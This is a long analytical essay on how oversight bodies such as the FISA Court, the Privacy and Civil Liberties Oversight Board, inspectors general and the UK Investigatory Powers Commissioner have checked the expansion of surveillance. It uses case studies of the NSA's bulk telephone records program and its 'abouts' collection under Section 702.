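# How well oversight bodies check the expansion of surveillance, and what that means for AI compute registries

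## The oversight bodies and what counts as checking an expansion

Surveillance oversight is the work of judges, boards and officials who decide whether an intelligence or police agency may use a covert power, or who later review how the agency used it. Part of their job is to notice expansion, which is the use of a surveillance power or its data for purposes, people or methods beyond those that lawmakers or a court first approved. When Congress set up one such body after the attacks of September 11, 2001, one reason it gave was that a government with new powers needs stronger checks to keep it from using those powers for other ends (*42 USC 2000ee*).

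The public records of three American oversight bodies and one British one are detailed enough to judge how well such bodies check the expansion of surveillance. Those records also bear on a newer proposal, the compute registry, which would list who owns or rents large amounts of AI computing power and where it is. A government could also use the registry for other purposes.

### Four kinds of overseer

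Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, in 1978 to rule on requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance before agencies carry it out. According to the court, the Chief Justice designates its 11 judges from among the federal district judges, for at most seven years each. *50 USC 1803* bars them from serving a second term. They keep their life tenure as district judges, so no president can dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling.

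The hearings are closed, and normally the government is the only party. A judge sees what the government submits, along with a written analysis by one of the court's own lawyers, and can demand more, including an account of earlier breaches. The judge can then refuse the request, narrow it or attach conditions. The Attorney General's yearly statistics understate this scrutiny because they generally leave out requests that the government rewrote or withdrew after learning of a judge's doubts. A count that starts from the drafts shows that, of 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2023–2024, judges denied 29 in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, about a quarter in all. Most of these decisions concern particular targets, though, and do not determine how far the power as a whole should reach.

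To offset the one-sided hearings, the court can appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert who makes arguments the government would not. It must do so when an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The judges therefore decide both whether a reading of the law is new and whether anyone will argue against it.

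The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board) reviews and advises on counterterrorism programs. The president appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and three make a quorum. The board may see any relevant record in the executive branch, including classified ones, with an exception for covert action. To get documents from a company, it has to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena, and the Attorney General may refuse with a written explanation. Most of the board's work comes after the fact, though it also comments on proposed laws and policies. It cannot issue orders. If an agency goes ahead with a proposal the board advised against, the board's remedy is to list the case in a report to Congress.

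The board's statute does not specify who may remove a member. President Trump fired two members in 2025, and their challenge was still before an appeals court in November 2026, according to James (2026) in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Their position looks weak because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360 reported in *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

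Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) lists their tools as audits, investigations, inspections and evaluations, all of which mainly cover what an agency has already done. The president appoints inspectors general at the major agencies, and the Senate confirms them. The president may remove them after giving Congress 30 days' written notice with reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General*. Inspectors general have access to all agency records relevant to an inquiry, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Inspector General Act. They report their findings to the agency's head and to Congress and recommend changes, but they cannot order a program to stop.

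Inspectors general are less independent when they investigate surveillance. Under the general rule in *IG Act*, published by HUD OIG, the housing department's inspector general, an agency head supervises the inspector general but may not block an audit or investigation. A special provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, overrides that rule at the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. It lets the Attorney General forbid the inspector general to carry out or complete an inquiry that needs sensitive information on intelligence matters. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Defense the same power over the Pentagon's inspector general, including the power to stop such an inquiry before it starts. The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs most US interception.

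In Britain one office both approves the use of surveillance powers and inspects it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who heads a group of judicial commissioners. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the prime minister appoints them for renewable three-year terms on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the UK's judiciaries. Removing one requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Officials must give the Commissioner the documents and information he asks for. The most intrusive powers are subject to a "double lock", in which a minister signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it before the powers can be used. If a judicial commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Commissioner to reconsider, and the Commissioner's refusal is final.

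The same office inspects how agencies used their powers. It oversees more than 600 public authorities, according to a written statement to Parliament by the prime minister (Starmer, 2025). After an inspection, the Commissioner mainly issues findings and recommendations, much as an American inspector general does. Unlike an inspector general, the office also approves warrants, so an agency that ignores its recommendations will soon have to ask it for approval.

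### How Section 702 works

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Under it, US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set the subjects on which agencies may collect in documents called certifications. The four current certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The government submits them to the FISA Court with rules on targeting, minimization and querying. The court checks that the certifications and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but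 does not rule on individual targets. If it finds a defect, it orders the government to correct it within 30 days or stop. Three NSA analysts review each proposed target, as the intelligence agencies explain in their guide *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, and the government then compels companies to hand over the target's messages. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and have never produced a reliable estimate of how often this happens. Minimization rules limit how long agencies keep the data and who may see it. A query is a search of data the agencies already hold, for instance by name or phone number. It must be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence, and the FBI approves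 its own queries about Americans without a warrant. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but authorizations already in force run until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The current ones expire on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

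### Four routes of expansion

Surveillance can expand through a new legal interpretation, a new statute, practices that gradually exceed the rules, or a data source the rules do not cover. The route largely determines which overseer can see the expansion.

In a new legal interpretation, officials or judges read more into a law without changing its words. In 2006, for example, the FISA Court accepted that the phone records of most Americans could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The court is well placed to catch this kind of expansion if the government brings the new reading to it. However, officials do not have to show a judge a new reading if the activity it covers needs no application to the court.

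A new statute is the most open way to expand surveillance. In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also added the international drug trade to the subjects of collection and widened the class of companies that must assist. None of the four overseers can veto an act of Congress. The FISA Court can require the new certification to comply with the Constitution, and the privacy board can advise, but if the law is valid, the expansion stands. The expansion may also be a good idea, since the term as defined here covers changes that most people would welcome as well as abuses.

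Practice drifts when staff use a power in ways the rules forbid and the habit spreads. FBI personnel did this for years when they searched Section 702 data for information about Americans without meeting the standard for a query. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff quote the Justice Department's inspector general, who wrote in October 2025 that such searches had been "pervasive just a few years ago". Audits and inspections can find drift because it leaves traces in logs. Prior approval is much less effective against drift, since a judge who approves a set of rules cannot see how analysts will later apply them.

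In the last route, agencies bypass the rules altogether by buying personal data, such as phone location records, from data brokers. Civil liberties groups call this the data broker loophole. A purchase involves no order to a phone company and no certification, so it never comes before the FISA Court. An inspector general has a better chance of checking it, because the job covers everything the agency does. The privacy board could also review a purchase, but only if it relates to counterterrorism.

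### Why a compliance rate does not measure expansion

Governments usually defend their oversight by pointing to compliance. Starmer told Parliament that the Commissioner had found continuing "good levels of compliance" in 2024. In a report issued while the board lacked a quorum, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff put compliance with the Section 702 targeting rules at no less than 99.82% for the NSA and 99.96% for the FBI from 2021 through 2024. Those figures address the legitimate concern that analysts might be targeting Americans, or foreigners of no intelligence interest, but they can't show whether the program has grown beyond its original purpose.

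A compliance rate is the share of decisions that obey the rules in force at the time. Suppose an agency has 1,000 targets, all within the rules except 20 drug traffickers, whom no certification covers. Its compliance rate is 98%. If lawmakers then add a certification on drugs, the rate rises to 100% although the agency has changed nothing, and it stays there if the agency then targets 5,000 more traffickers. Something close to this happened in the years the official figures cover. The certifications in force in 2023 did not cover someone abroad whose only intelligence value lay in the drug trade, but the new one that the FISA Court approved in 2025 did.

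A compliance failure is a breach of the existing rules, and it may have nothing to do with expansion. Agencies report an improper query to Congress and the FISA Court even when the cause was a typing error. The FBI's improper searches for Americans were both compliance failures and a form of expansion, because staff broke the rules by using the data for things the rules did not allow. Compliance rates are useful for tracking that kind of drift, so an improvement in them matters. In the first months after the 2024 act, 98.5% of the FBI's queries about Americans met the rules.

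Counts of use have a different weakness, because use can fall while legal powers grow. The number of those queries fell by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. In the same period, Congress widened the permitted subjects of collection and the range of companies covered. The 2024 act also removed most of the FBI's authority to search the data purely for evidence of a crime. A single measure of "more" or "less" surveillance would hide these opposing changes. Purposes, people and methods need to be tracked separately and compared with what lawmakers or a court first approved, not with last year's rules.

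### Five questions for each case

Whether an overseer checked an expansion, or merely left a record of it, comes down to five questions:

1. When did the expansion begin?
2. When did the overseer learn of it?
3. From whom?
4. What did the overseer order?
5. Did the limit last?

An expansion begins when an agency first uses a power or data in a new way, which may be years before the public hears of it. The agency goes unchecked from that date until the date the overseer discovers the new use. For secret programs, both dates come from declassified documents and are sometimes approximate.

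An overseer who hears only from the agency depends on the agency's candor and on how well it understands its own systems. The main other sources are inspections, leaks and complaints. Companies are occasionally a source too, when they challenge directives in court. Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance directives in 2007 and lost before the FISA Court. In 2022, a company whose name is still secret challenged a Section 702 directive and got it modified, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2023.

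"Order" applies only loosely to the privacy board and the inspectors general, whose strongest tool is a recommendation. For them, the test is whether the agency changed course. An overseer may also learn of an expansion early and approve it. This leaves the expansion in place, but it should not count as a failure to notice.

The last question takes the longest to answer because a limit can hold for years and then fail when Congress rewrites the law or the agency finds another way to get the same data. A limit can also remain in force after the body that was supposed to monitor it is gone, which is a real possibility for the privacy board since it lost most of its members in 2025.

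## The US bulk telephone records program, 2001 to 2020

For about 14 years, the NSA collected records of most telephone calls made in the United States. These records, known as metadata, contained the phone numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not its content. The program began on the president's authority alone. The FISA Court later secretly accepted a new reading of an existing law as the program's legal basis. The government declassified many of the court's orders after 2013, so outsiders can now see what the judges knew at each stage.

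### From presidential authority to court approval

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) dates the program to October 2001, when President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk, along with the contents of some international communications. Bush cited the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks and renewed the authorization every month or two. Officials told key members of Congress and the FISA Court's presiding judge that the program existed, but they did not ask the court to approve any bulk collection until 2004.

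That request concerned internet metadata. Justice Department lawyers had come to doubt the legal basis for parts of the program, and Bush stopped the internet metadata collection in March 2004. The government then turned to a law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials or the addresses on an email. In July 2004, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the collection under that law. She accepted that a huge set of records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations even if only a tiny share had a direct bearing on them, because analysts needed the larger set to find that share. She also limited the collection to channels relatively likely to carry messages of counterterrorism interest.

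The phone records program came before the court two years later, after journalists had started asking questions. In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without warrants. The article did not mention phone records, but the companies that supplied them became uneasy, and by early 2006 reporters at *USA Today* were investigating. The government responded by seeking a court order to compel the companies to hand over the records, which the NSA had by then been collecting for more than four years.

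### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Under a 1998 provision, the FBI could get records from only four kinds of business, such as phone carriers and car rental firms, and only if it had specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone and dropped the need for facts about the person. In March 2006, Congress tightened the law slightly by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Lawmakers debated this wording in public while government lawyers were secretly preparing to use Section 215 to collect the whole country's phone records.

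The government's application in May 2006 borrowed Kollar-Kotelly's reasoning. Its lawyers argued that terrorists use telephones, so the nation's phone records must contain traces of their calls. Analysts could find those traces by starting from a suspicious number and following its contacts, but only if they had an archive to search. The lawyers concluded that the entire archive was relevant because "the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

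A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later called this argument circular. If the government can make records relevant by inventing a tool that needs all of them, the word "relevant" limits collection only to what the government has the technology to process. Terrorists also rent cars, book hotel rooms and use credit cards, so the same argument would cover everyone's rental, hotel and credit card records. This objection is hard to answer because the government's reasoning did not depend on the records being phone records.

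The government also did not address several difficulties in its legal memorandum. It did not discuss whether Kollar-Kotelly's limit on channels made her decision a poor precedent for collecting nearly everything, or whether Section 215, a law about existing business records, allowed a court to order companies to hand over new ones every day. The statute provided for the FBI to receive the records, but these would go to the NSA. Another law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government did not raise that problem with the court until late 2008, and no opposing lawyer was present to raise it sooner.

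On May 24, 2006, a day after the date on the memorandum, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order. He wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed it. The NSA kept receiving the same records without a break.

Howard set rules for using the records. The government had proposed most of these rules. Before searching for a number, the NSA needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group. Analysts could then look up the numbers in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA had to destroy the records after five years. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days. But no judge wrote out the legal reasoning for the phone program until Judge Claire Eagan did so on August 29, 2013, more than seven years after the court began supervising the program and 12 weeks after the public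 learned about it.

### The alert list and the court's 2009 orders

The rule on suspicion was the main protection for people whose records the NSA held, and the NSA broke it from the start. Before the court became involved, the agency had built an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, a computer system compared incoming phone records with the list and notified analysts of any match. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued by Judge Reggie Walton on March 2, reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list as of January 15, 2009, about 11%, had met the required standard.

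The court learned of this from the government. Justice Department officials attended an NSA briefing in January 2009, worked out what the alert list did in the exchanges that followed, and notified the court on January 15. Until then, the NSA had given the judges a different account. In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA said the list had 3,980 entries and claimed that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It repeated a similar description in every later report through December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the first version had asked colleagues to check its accuracy, but nobody corrected it.

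On January 28, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded that the government say who in the executive branch had known what was on the list, and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators. In its reply, the U.S. government (2009) conceded that its descriptions had been inaccurate but asked the court to leave the court's order unchanged. It explained that some NSA staff had believed the rules covered only "archived" data, not records on their way into the database. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", since it would let the NSA escape the rules by deciding when to archive data.

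The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave a second explanation, that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. This was probably closer to the truth, but it left the court in a worse position, because a judge who can punish an agency for lying in its sworn reports still has no obvious way to detect a mistake that the agency has not noticed.

Other breaches came to light as the NSA reviewed its systems:

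- In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realizing they were doing so, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard.
- The NSA responded with training and a software change, but in December 2008 and January 2009 two analysts searched for another 280 unapproved foreign numbers.
- A second automated tool had been running unapproved numbers against the records since May 2006. The NSA discovered this on February 18, 2009, a month after the first notice to the court.

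In his March 2 order, Walton concluded that the court had approved the program on the basis of "a flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records. He wrote that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively" and that the court had lost confidence in the government's efforts to comply. He barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's case-by-case approval. The only exception was for an imminent threat to life, when the NSA could search first but the government had to notify the court by the end of the next business day.

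Walton nevertheless allowed the collection itself to continue, because officials had repeatedly sworn that the program was vital to national security and the court had already found it lawful if the NSA followed the rules. He observed that nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, which would ordinarily be enough for a judge to refuse such an application. He also questioned the program's value. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that resulted from them. Walton told the government to explain how these results justified keeping so much information about Americans.

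On April 30, the NSA reported to the Justice Department that analysts were still querying and storing records in breach of the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. In June, the government told the court that the NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, in a database that other intelligence agencies could open. In response, Walton required weekly reports of everything the NSA shared from the program. The government submitted the results of its full technical review in August. On September 3, Walton ended the six-month restriction on access and let the NSA decide for itself again which numbers to search, under more detailed rules. In November, according to the Clearinghouse, he found the NSA's new reports too thin and ordered more rigorous ones.

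### Whether the 2009 orders show oversight working

Rachel Brand, a member of the privacy board, argued in 2014 that the program's existing checks worked. She pointed out that the government had reported its own violations and the court had supervised the corrections, all years before anyone leaked the program. The later record partly supports her. Between late 2009 and late 2013, the government reported ten kinds of violation to the court, nearly all of them isolated. In one case, an analyst mistyped an email address and sent information to the wrong person. Two failures were larger, though both were accidental. The NSA kept nearly 3,000 files of records past the five-year limit, and it received a large quantity of customers' credit card numbers from a phone company. But it was no longer running daily searches with thousands of unapproved numbers.

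However, the alert list broke the court's rules for almost 32 months before the court found out, and during that time the judges approved several renewals based on false information. They had no independent way to check what they were told, and the NSA itself conducted the review that uncovered the second tool.

Brand's argument also covers only half of what an overseer should check. Walton dealt with a compliance failure in how the NSA searched the records. The expansion was the collection of nearly everyone's records under a law about records relevant to an investigation, and it continued at full scale during the six months of restrictions. Walton had an unusually good opportunity to reconsider whether the law allowed this, because he had lost confidence in the agency, doubted the program's results, and noted that the collection would normally be unacceptable. He relied instead on the court's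 earlier findings, although no judge had yet written an opinion explaining them for phone records. The 2009 orders therefore show that the court enforced its rules once it knew of a breach, but not that it checked the expansion.

### The leak and the privacy board's findings

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a FISA Court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day, records of all its customers' calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad. Americans first learned of the program that day, as Judge Gerard Lynch noted in the appeals court case *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015).

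The privacy board could hardly have caught the program earlier. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the leak. Its other four members had already chosen to examine a different surveillance program, Section 702. A week after the leak, 13 senators asked the board to investigate both programs. The board received classified opinions and briefings, and it reported on phone records in January 2014.

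The board split 3 to 2 on whether the program was legal. David Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it and that it had to end. In their view, the records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and records of everyone's calls could not all be relevant to an investigation. They also found that Section 215 did not allow the government to demand future records day by day, that it gave the NSA no role, and that the program violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The majority did not accept that Congress had approved the program by twice extending Section 215 while it was running, partly because the public had no way of knowing what the law now meant.

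Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Both considered the government's reading of the law reasonable and stressed that many judges had accepted it, at least 15 by Cook's count. Brand thought the courts should settle the legal question, since the board had no opposing lawyers to brief it and was poorly suited to second-guessing a long-standing interpretation. She also thought it unfair to tell officials who had acted in good faith that they had been breaking the law for years. Cook feared that such retrospective judgments would make intelligence agencies too cautious.

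The number of judges who approved the program is weaker evidence of its legality than it looks. Almost all of them sat on the FISA Court, where they heard only the government, and for seven years none of them wrote down the program's legal basis. One judge, William Pauley, upheld it in December 2013 after hearing both sides in open court, so secrecy alone does not explain the dissenters' reading. Despite the split vote, all five members accepted that the program was constitutional under existing Supreme Court precedent and wanted immediate limits on it, including shorter storage and fewer steps from the original number.

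### What the records achieved against terrorism

After the leak, intelligence officials compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programs had contributed. Phone records from Section 215 played a part in 12 of them, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined each one. In five cases, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection to the United States. In most of the others, the records repeated what the FBI had found by other means. The board knew of no case in which the program had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack.

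Officials often cited Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered that plot by monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email. The phone records later supplied a new number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. The board found one case in which the records arguably led to a previously unknown suspect. They connected a number in Somalia to Basaaly Moalin in San Diego, one of four men convicted in 2013 of funding the terrorist group Al Shabaab. Moalin had no part in planning an attack, and his number had already come up in other FBI investigations.

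Brand objected that past successes were the wrong test. She argued that the ability to search years of records from several companies at once might be decisive in an emergency, and she cited officials who believed the program could have prevented the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. The majority answered that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to only that number. The majority had the better argument on this example. Brand's general point is harder to disprove, since a safeguard against rare events may go unused for a long time, but the program had also given no warning of several attempted terrorist attacks while it was running.

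Cook also disagreed with the majority's analysis of the program's results, but she still concluded that the government had not shown that the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

President Barack Obama announced two changes in January 2014, after the board's members had briefed him but shortly before the board published its report. Analysts would be able to follow contacts only two steps from the original number, and the FISA Court would have to approve each number before a search. The court adopted both changes on February 5. Walton had imposed much the same requirement for court approval in March 2009 and lifted it that September.

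### The appeals court ruling and the USA FREEDOM Act

The leak also made it possible to challenge the program in an ordinary court. The Supreme Court had thrown out an earlier surveillance case, brought by Amnesty International and others, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued over the phone records on June 11, 2013. The leaked order solved that problem for the ACLU because it covered Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer. emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015) quotes the appeals court as writing that the plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had their records.

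Pauley dismissed the suit, but the appeals court reversed him in May 2015. Lynch wrote that the program went beyond what Congress had authorized. The FISA Court had renewed the program 41 times by then. The appeals court did not decide whether the program was constitutional and left it to the trial judge to reconsider an injunction, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). It saw little need to halt the collection immediately because Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* (2015).

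Congress was already debating whether to let Section 215 lapse, renew it unchanged or restrict it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015). The section expired briefly on June 1, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a transition of about six months. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a number with the FISA Court's approval. The act also created the court's amicus panel, a weaker version of the "special advocates" that the privacy board had recommended.

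This reversal might not have happened without the leak. The lawsuit, the board's study, Obama's limits and the new law all followed it within two years, whereas the previous seven years of court supervision had left the scope of the collection intact. Nobody can know whether the privacy board, newly staffed in 2013, would eventually have examined the phone records without the leak, and if it had, its findings might have stayed classified.

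The best evidence on the other side is the related internet program, which ended in 2011, two years before the Snowden leak. The NSA had committed serious violations there too, and it chose not to seek renewal after deciding that the program had limited value. A bulk program could therefore end without a leak, but no overseer forced the NSA to end this one. Kollar-Kotelly's 2004 decision had looked moderate partly because it restricted collection to data streams with a high concentration of foreign powers' messages. By the time the program ended, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*, collection had spread beyond those streams to communications that were mostly irrelevant to counterterrorism when viewed individually.

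The leak gave opponents the facts about the phone program and a way to challenge it in court, but publicity alone was not enough either. The FISA Court kept renewing the program for almost two years after the leak. In November 2014, a reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The approaching expiry of Section 215 finally gave Congress a reason to act, because the government would lose the whole power if Congress did nothing.

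### The successor program and its end

The new limit on bulk collection held, but the replacement program still gathered a large number of records because two steps from a single number can reach many people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. These totals include duplicates and calls by marketing businesses. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different phone numbers.

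The program cost over $100 million in its three years of operation, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The NSA repeatedly ran into inaccurate data and compliance problems, and errors came back despite considerable work to fix them. The NSA had already stopped using the program when the board published its findings and when Congress let the authority for it lapse in March 2020.

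## Collection of messages that mention a surveillance target, 2008 to 2024

The FISA Court had more success in limiting another NSA practice, known among officials as "abouts" collection, in which the agency collected emails and other internet messages because they mentioned a surveillance target. This took place under Section 702, so the government needed the court's approval every year. The NSA stopped it in 2017, while a judge was withholding that approval.

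### How the NSA collected messages about its targets

In 2011, the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91% came from the companies that provide email and similar services. The NSA got the rest through "upstream" collection, which intercepts messages as they cross the internet's main cables. Judge John Bates described how this worked in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011.

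An analyst chose a foreign target and entered an identifier for that person, such as an email address. Equipment on the cables then searched passing traffic for the identifier and copied any email that contained it, even if the email was between two other people and the identifier appeared only in the body. The court had accepted this in 2008 because the NSA was seeking information about the target, not about the other people.

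The equipment copied whole "transactions", sets of data packets that a computer reads as a unit, rather than individual messages. A transaction can hold one message or many, and the equipment usually could not distinguish between the two. Suppose a woman in Ohio loads 20 emails at once from a server abroad, and one of them mentions a target's address. The NSA would get all 20, even if the other 19 were between her and her neighbors. The agency had filters to exclude traffic within the United States, but they missed domestic messages that passed through a foreign server or an international link that the NSA was monitoring.

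### What the court learned in 2011

Since 2006, before Section 702 existed, the government had described upstream collection to the court more narrowly. It had said that this collection took only individual messages that were to or from a target, or that mentioned one in certain specific ways, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012). It had also said that collecting wholly domestic messages, whose sender and recipients are all in the United States, was little more than a theoretical possibility.

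On May 2, 2011, less than two weeks after applying for the yearly renewal, the government sent the court a "clarification" letter in which it disclosed for the first time that the NSA was collecting whole transactions. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major program; one of the earlier cases involved the alert list for phone records. Bates sent the government written questions, and in July the court warned Justice Department officials that it might be unable to approve the collection.

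The NSA then manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million it had acquired in the first half of 2011. About 90% contained a single message. Another 5,081 contained several, and ten of these included at least one wholly domestic message. The NSA concluded that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions with wholly domestic messages a year.

The reviewers had not checked the single messages for domestic ones. When the court asked, the NSA gave no estimate, but said domestic messages should be no more common there than in the bundles. Bates calculated that the rate in the bundles, 10 out of 5,081 or about 0.2%, would mean about 23,000 domestic messages among the 11.9 million single messages, or up to 46,000 a year.

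When the government declassified the opinion in August 2013, The Japan Times (2013) reported a total of up to 56,000 domestic messages a year, which matches the sum of the upper ends of the two estimates. That total is very uncertain because most of it depends on ten cases and on the assumption that domestic messages were as common among single messages as among bundles. It also counts each bundle once, however many domestic messages it held. And it leaves out messages involving Americans or people in the United States that had nothing to do with a target but arrived in the same bundle as one that did. Bates estimated that there were tens of thousands of these a year.

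### What Bates held unlawful

Bates did not rule against "abouts" collection itself. Section 702 requires rules designed to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring a message when it knows, at the time, that the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it collected domestic messages unintentionally, because its filters failed. Bates rejected this because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew it was collecting such messages. But the equipment could not identify any particular message as domestic when copying it, so Bates concluded that the targeting rules complied with the law. He added that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the restriction. Under his reasoning, equipment that could identify domestic messages as it copied them would have left the NSA with less legal room to collect.

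Bates ruled against the government on how the NSA handled the bundles after collecting them. The government had proposed to show analysts a warning banner and have them check only the messages they wanted to use. If an analyst did not notice a wholly domestic message, the bundle would stay in the NSA's general databases for at least five years, with nothing to mark it as a bundle. Bates held that this violated both the statute's minimization requirement and the Fourth Amendment, because it tended to maximize the storage of irrelevant information about Americans. The government pointed out that the affected messages were a tiny share of the 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year, but Bates replied that tens of thousands of private messages was still a very large number.

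He gave the government 30 days to correct the problem or stop collecting bundles, except those in which the target was known to be the person using the account. The government submitted new rules on October 31, and Bates approved them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of November 30. They changed the handling of upstream data in several ways:

- The NSA had to keep the riskiest bundles in a separate database, open only to specially trained analysts.
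- It had to mark any bundle that it moved from there into its general databases.
- It had to delete upstream data after two years instead of five, unless the data met the standards for keeping it longer.
- Analysts could not search upstream data using the names, addresses or other identifiers of known Americans.

The search ban was an exception to a wider relaxation that Bates approved in the same ruling. Until his October opinion, the NSA could not use Americans' identifiers to search any of its Section 702 data. The opinion allowed such searches of everything except the upstream data, if they met the usual standard for a query.

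The new rules did not settle what would happen to data the NSA already held. It is a crime to use information knowingly obtained through unauthorized surveillance, and Bates asked the government whether that law applied. The government argued that it did not, but in April 2012 it told the court that the NSA had decided to delete all the upstream data it could identify from before the new rules. The NSA had finished by that September.

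### The forbidden searches

NSA analysts violated the search ban. The agency's inspector general examined searches from the first three months of 2015 that used the identifiers of certain Americans whom the NSA was already targeting under other parts of the surveillance act. Analysts had run some of these searches on upstream data. The inspector general's report is dated January 7, 2016, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* (2017). The number of improper searches is still secret, but further reviews by the inspector general and the NSA's compliance office suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they examined.

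On October 24, 2016, the government told the court orally about the scale of the problem for the first time. Judge Rosemary Collyer had two days left to rule on that year's renewal, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), which she issued the following April. The inspector general does not report to the court, so Collyer had to wait for the government to pass on the findings.

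Paul Morris, an NSA lawyer, later explained the delay in testimony quoted by the blog emptywheel (2017). He said that the NSA had reported some initial errors, he believed in 2015, and that its reviewers were still trying to establish how large the problem was. At a hearing on October 26, Collyer blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA, because officials had not mentioned the reviews when they appeared before her three weeks earlier. She called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". Her April opinion also criticized an eleven-month delay in reporting a related problem, which the government attributed partly to the NSA's work on a remedy. Collyer replied that preliminary notices are meant to inform the court while an agency is still investigating, which also answers Morris's explanation.

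The NSA attributed most of the improper searches to human error, but the design of its software contributed. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. The early reviews missed systems that were not connected to the NSA's audit software. In March 2017, the agency was still trying to identify every system that held upstream data and every tool that could search it.

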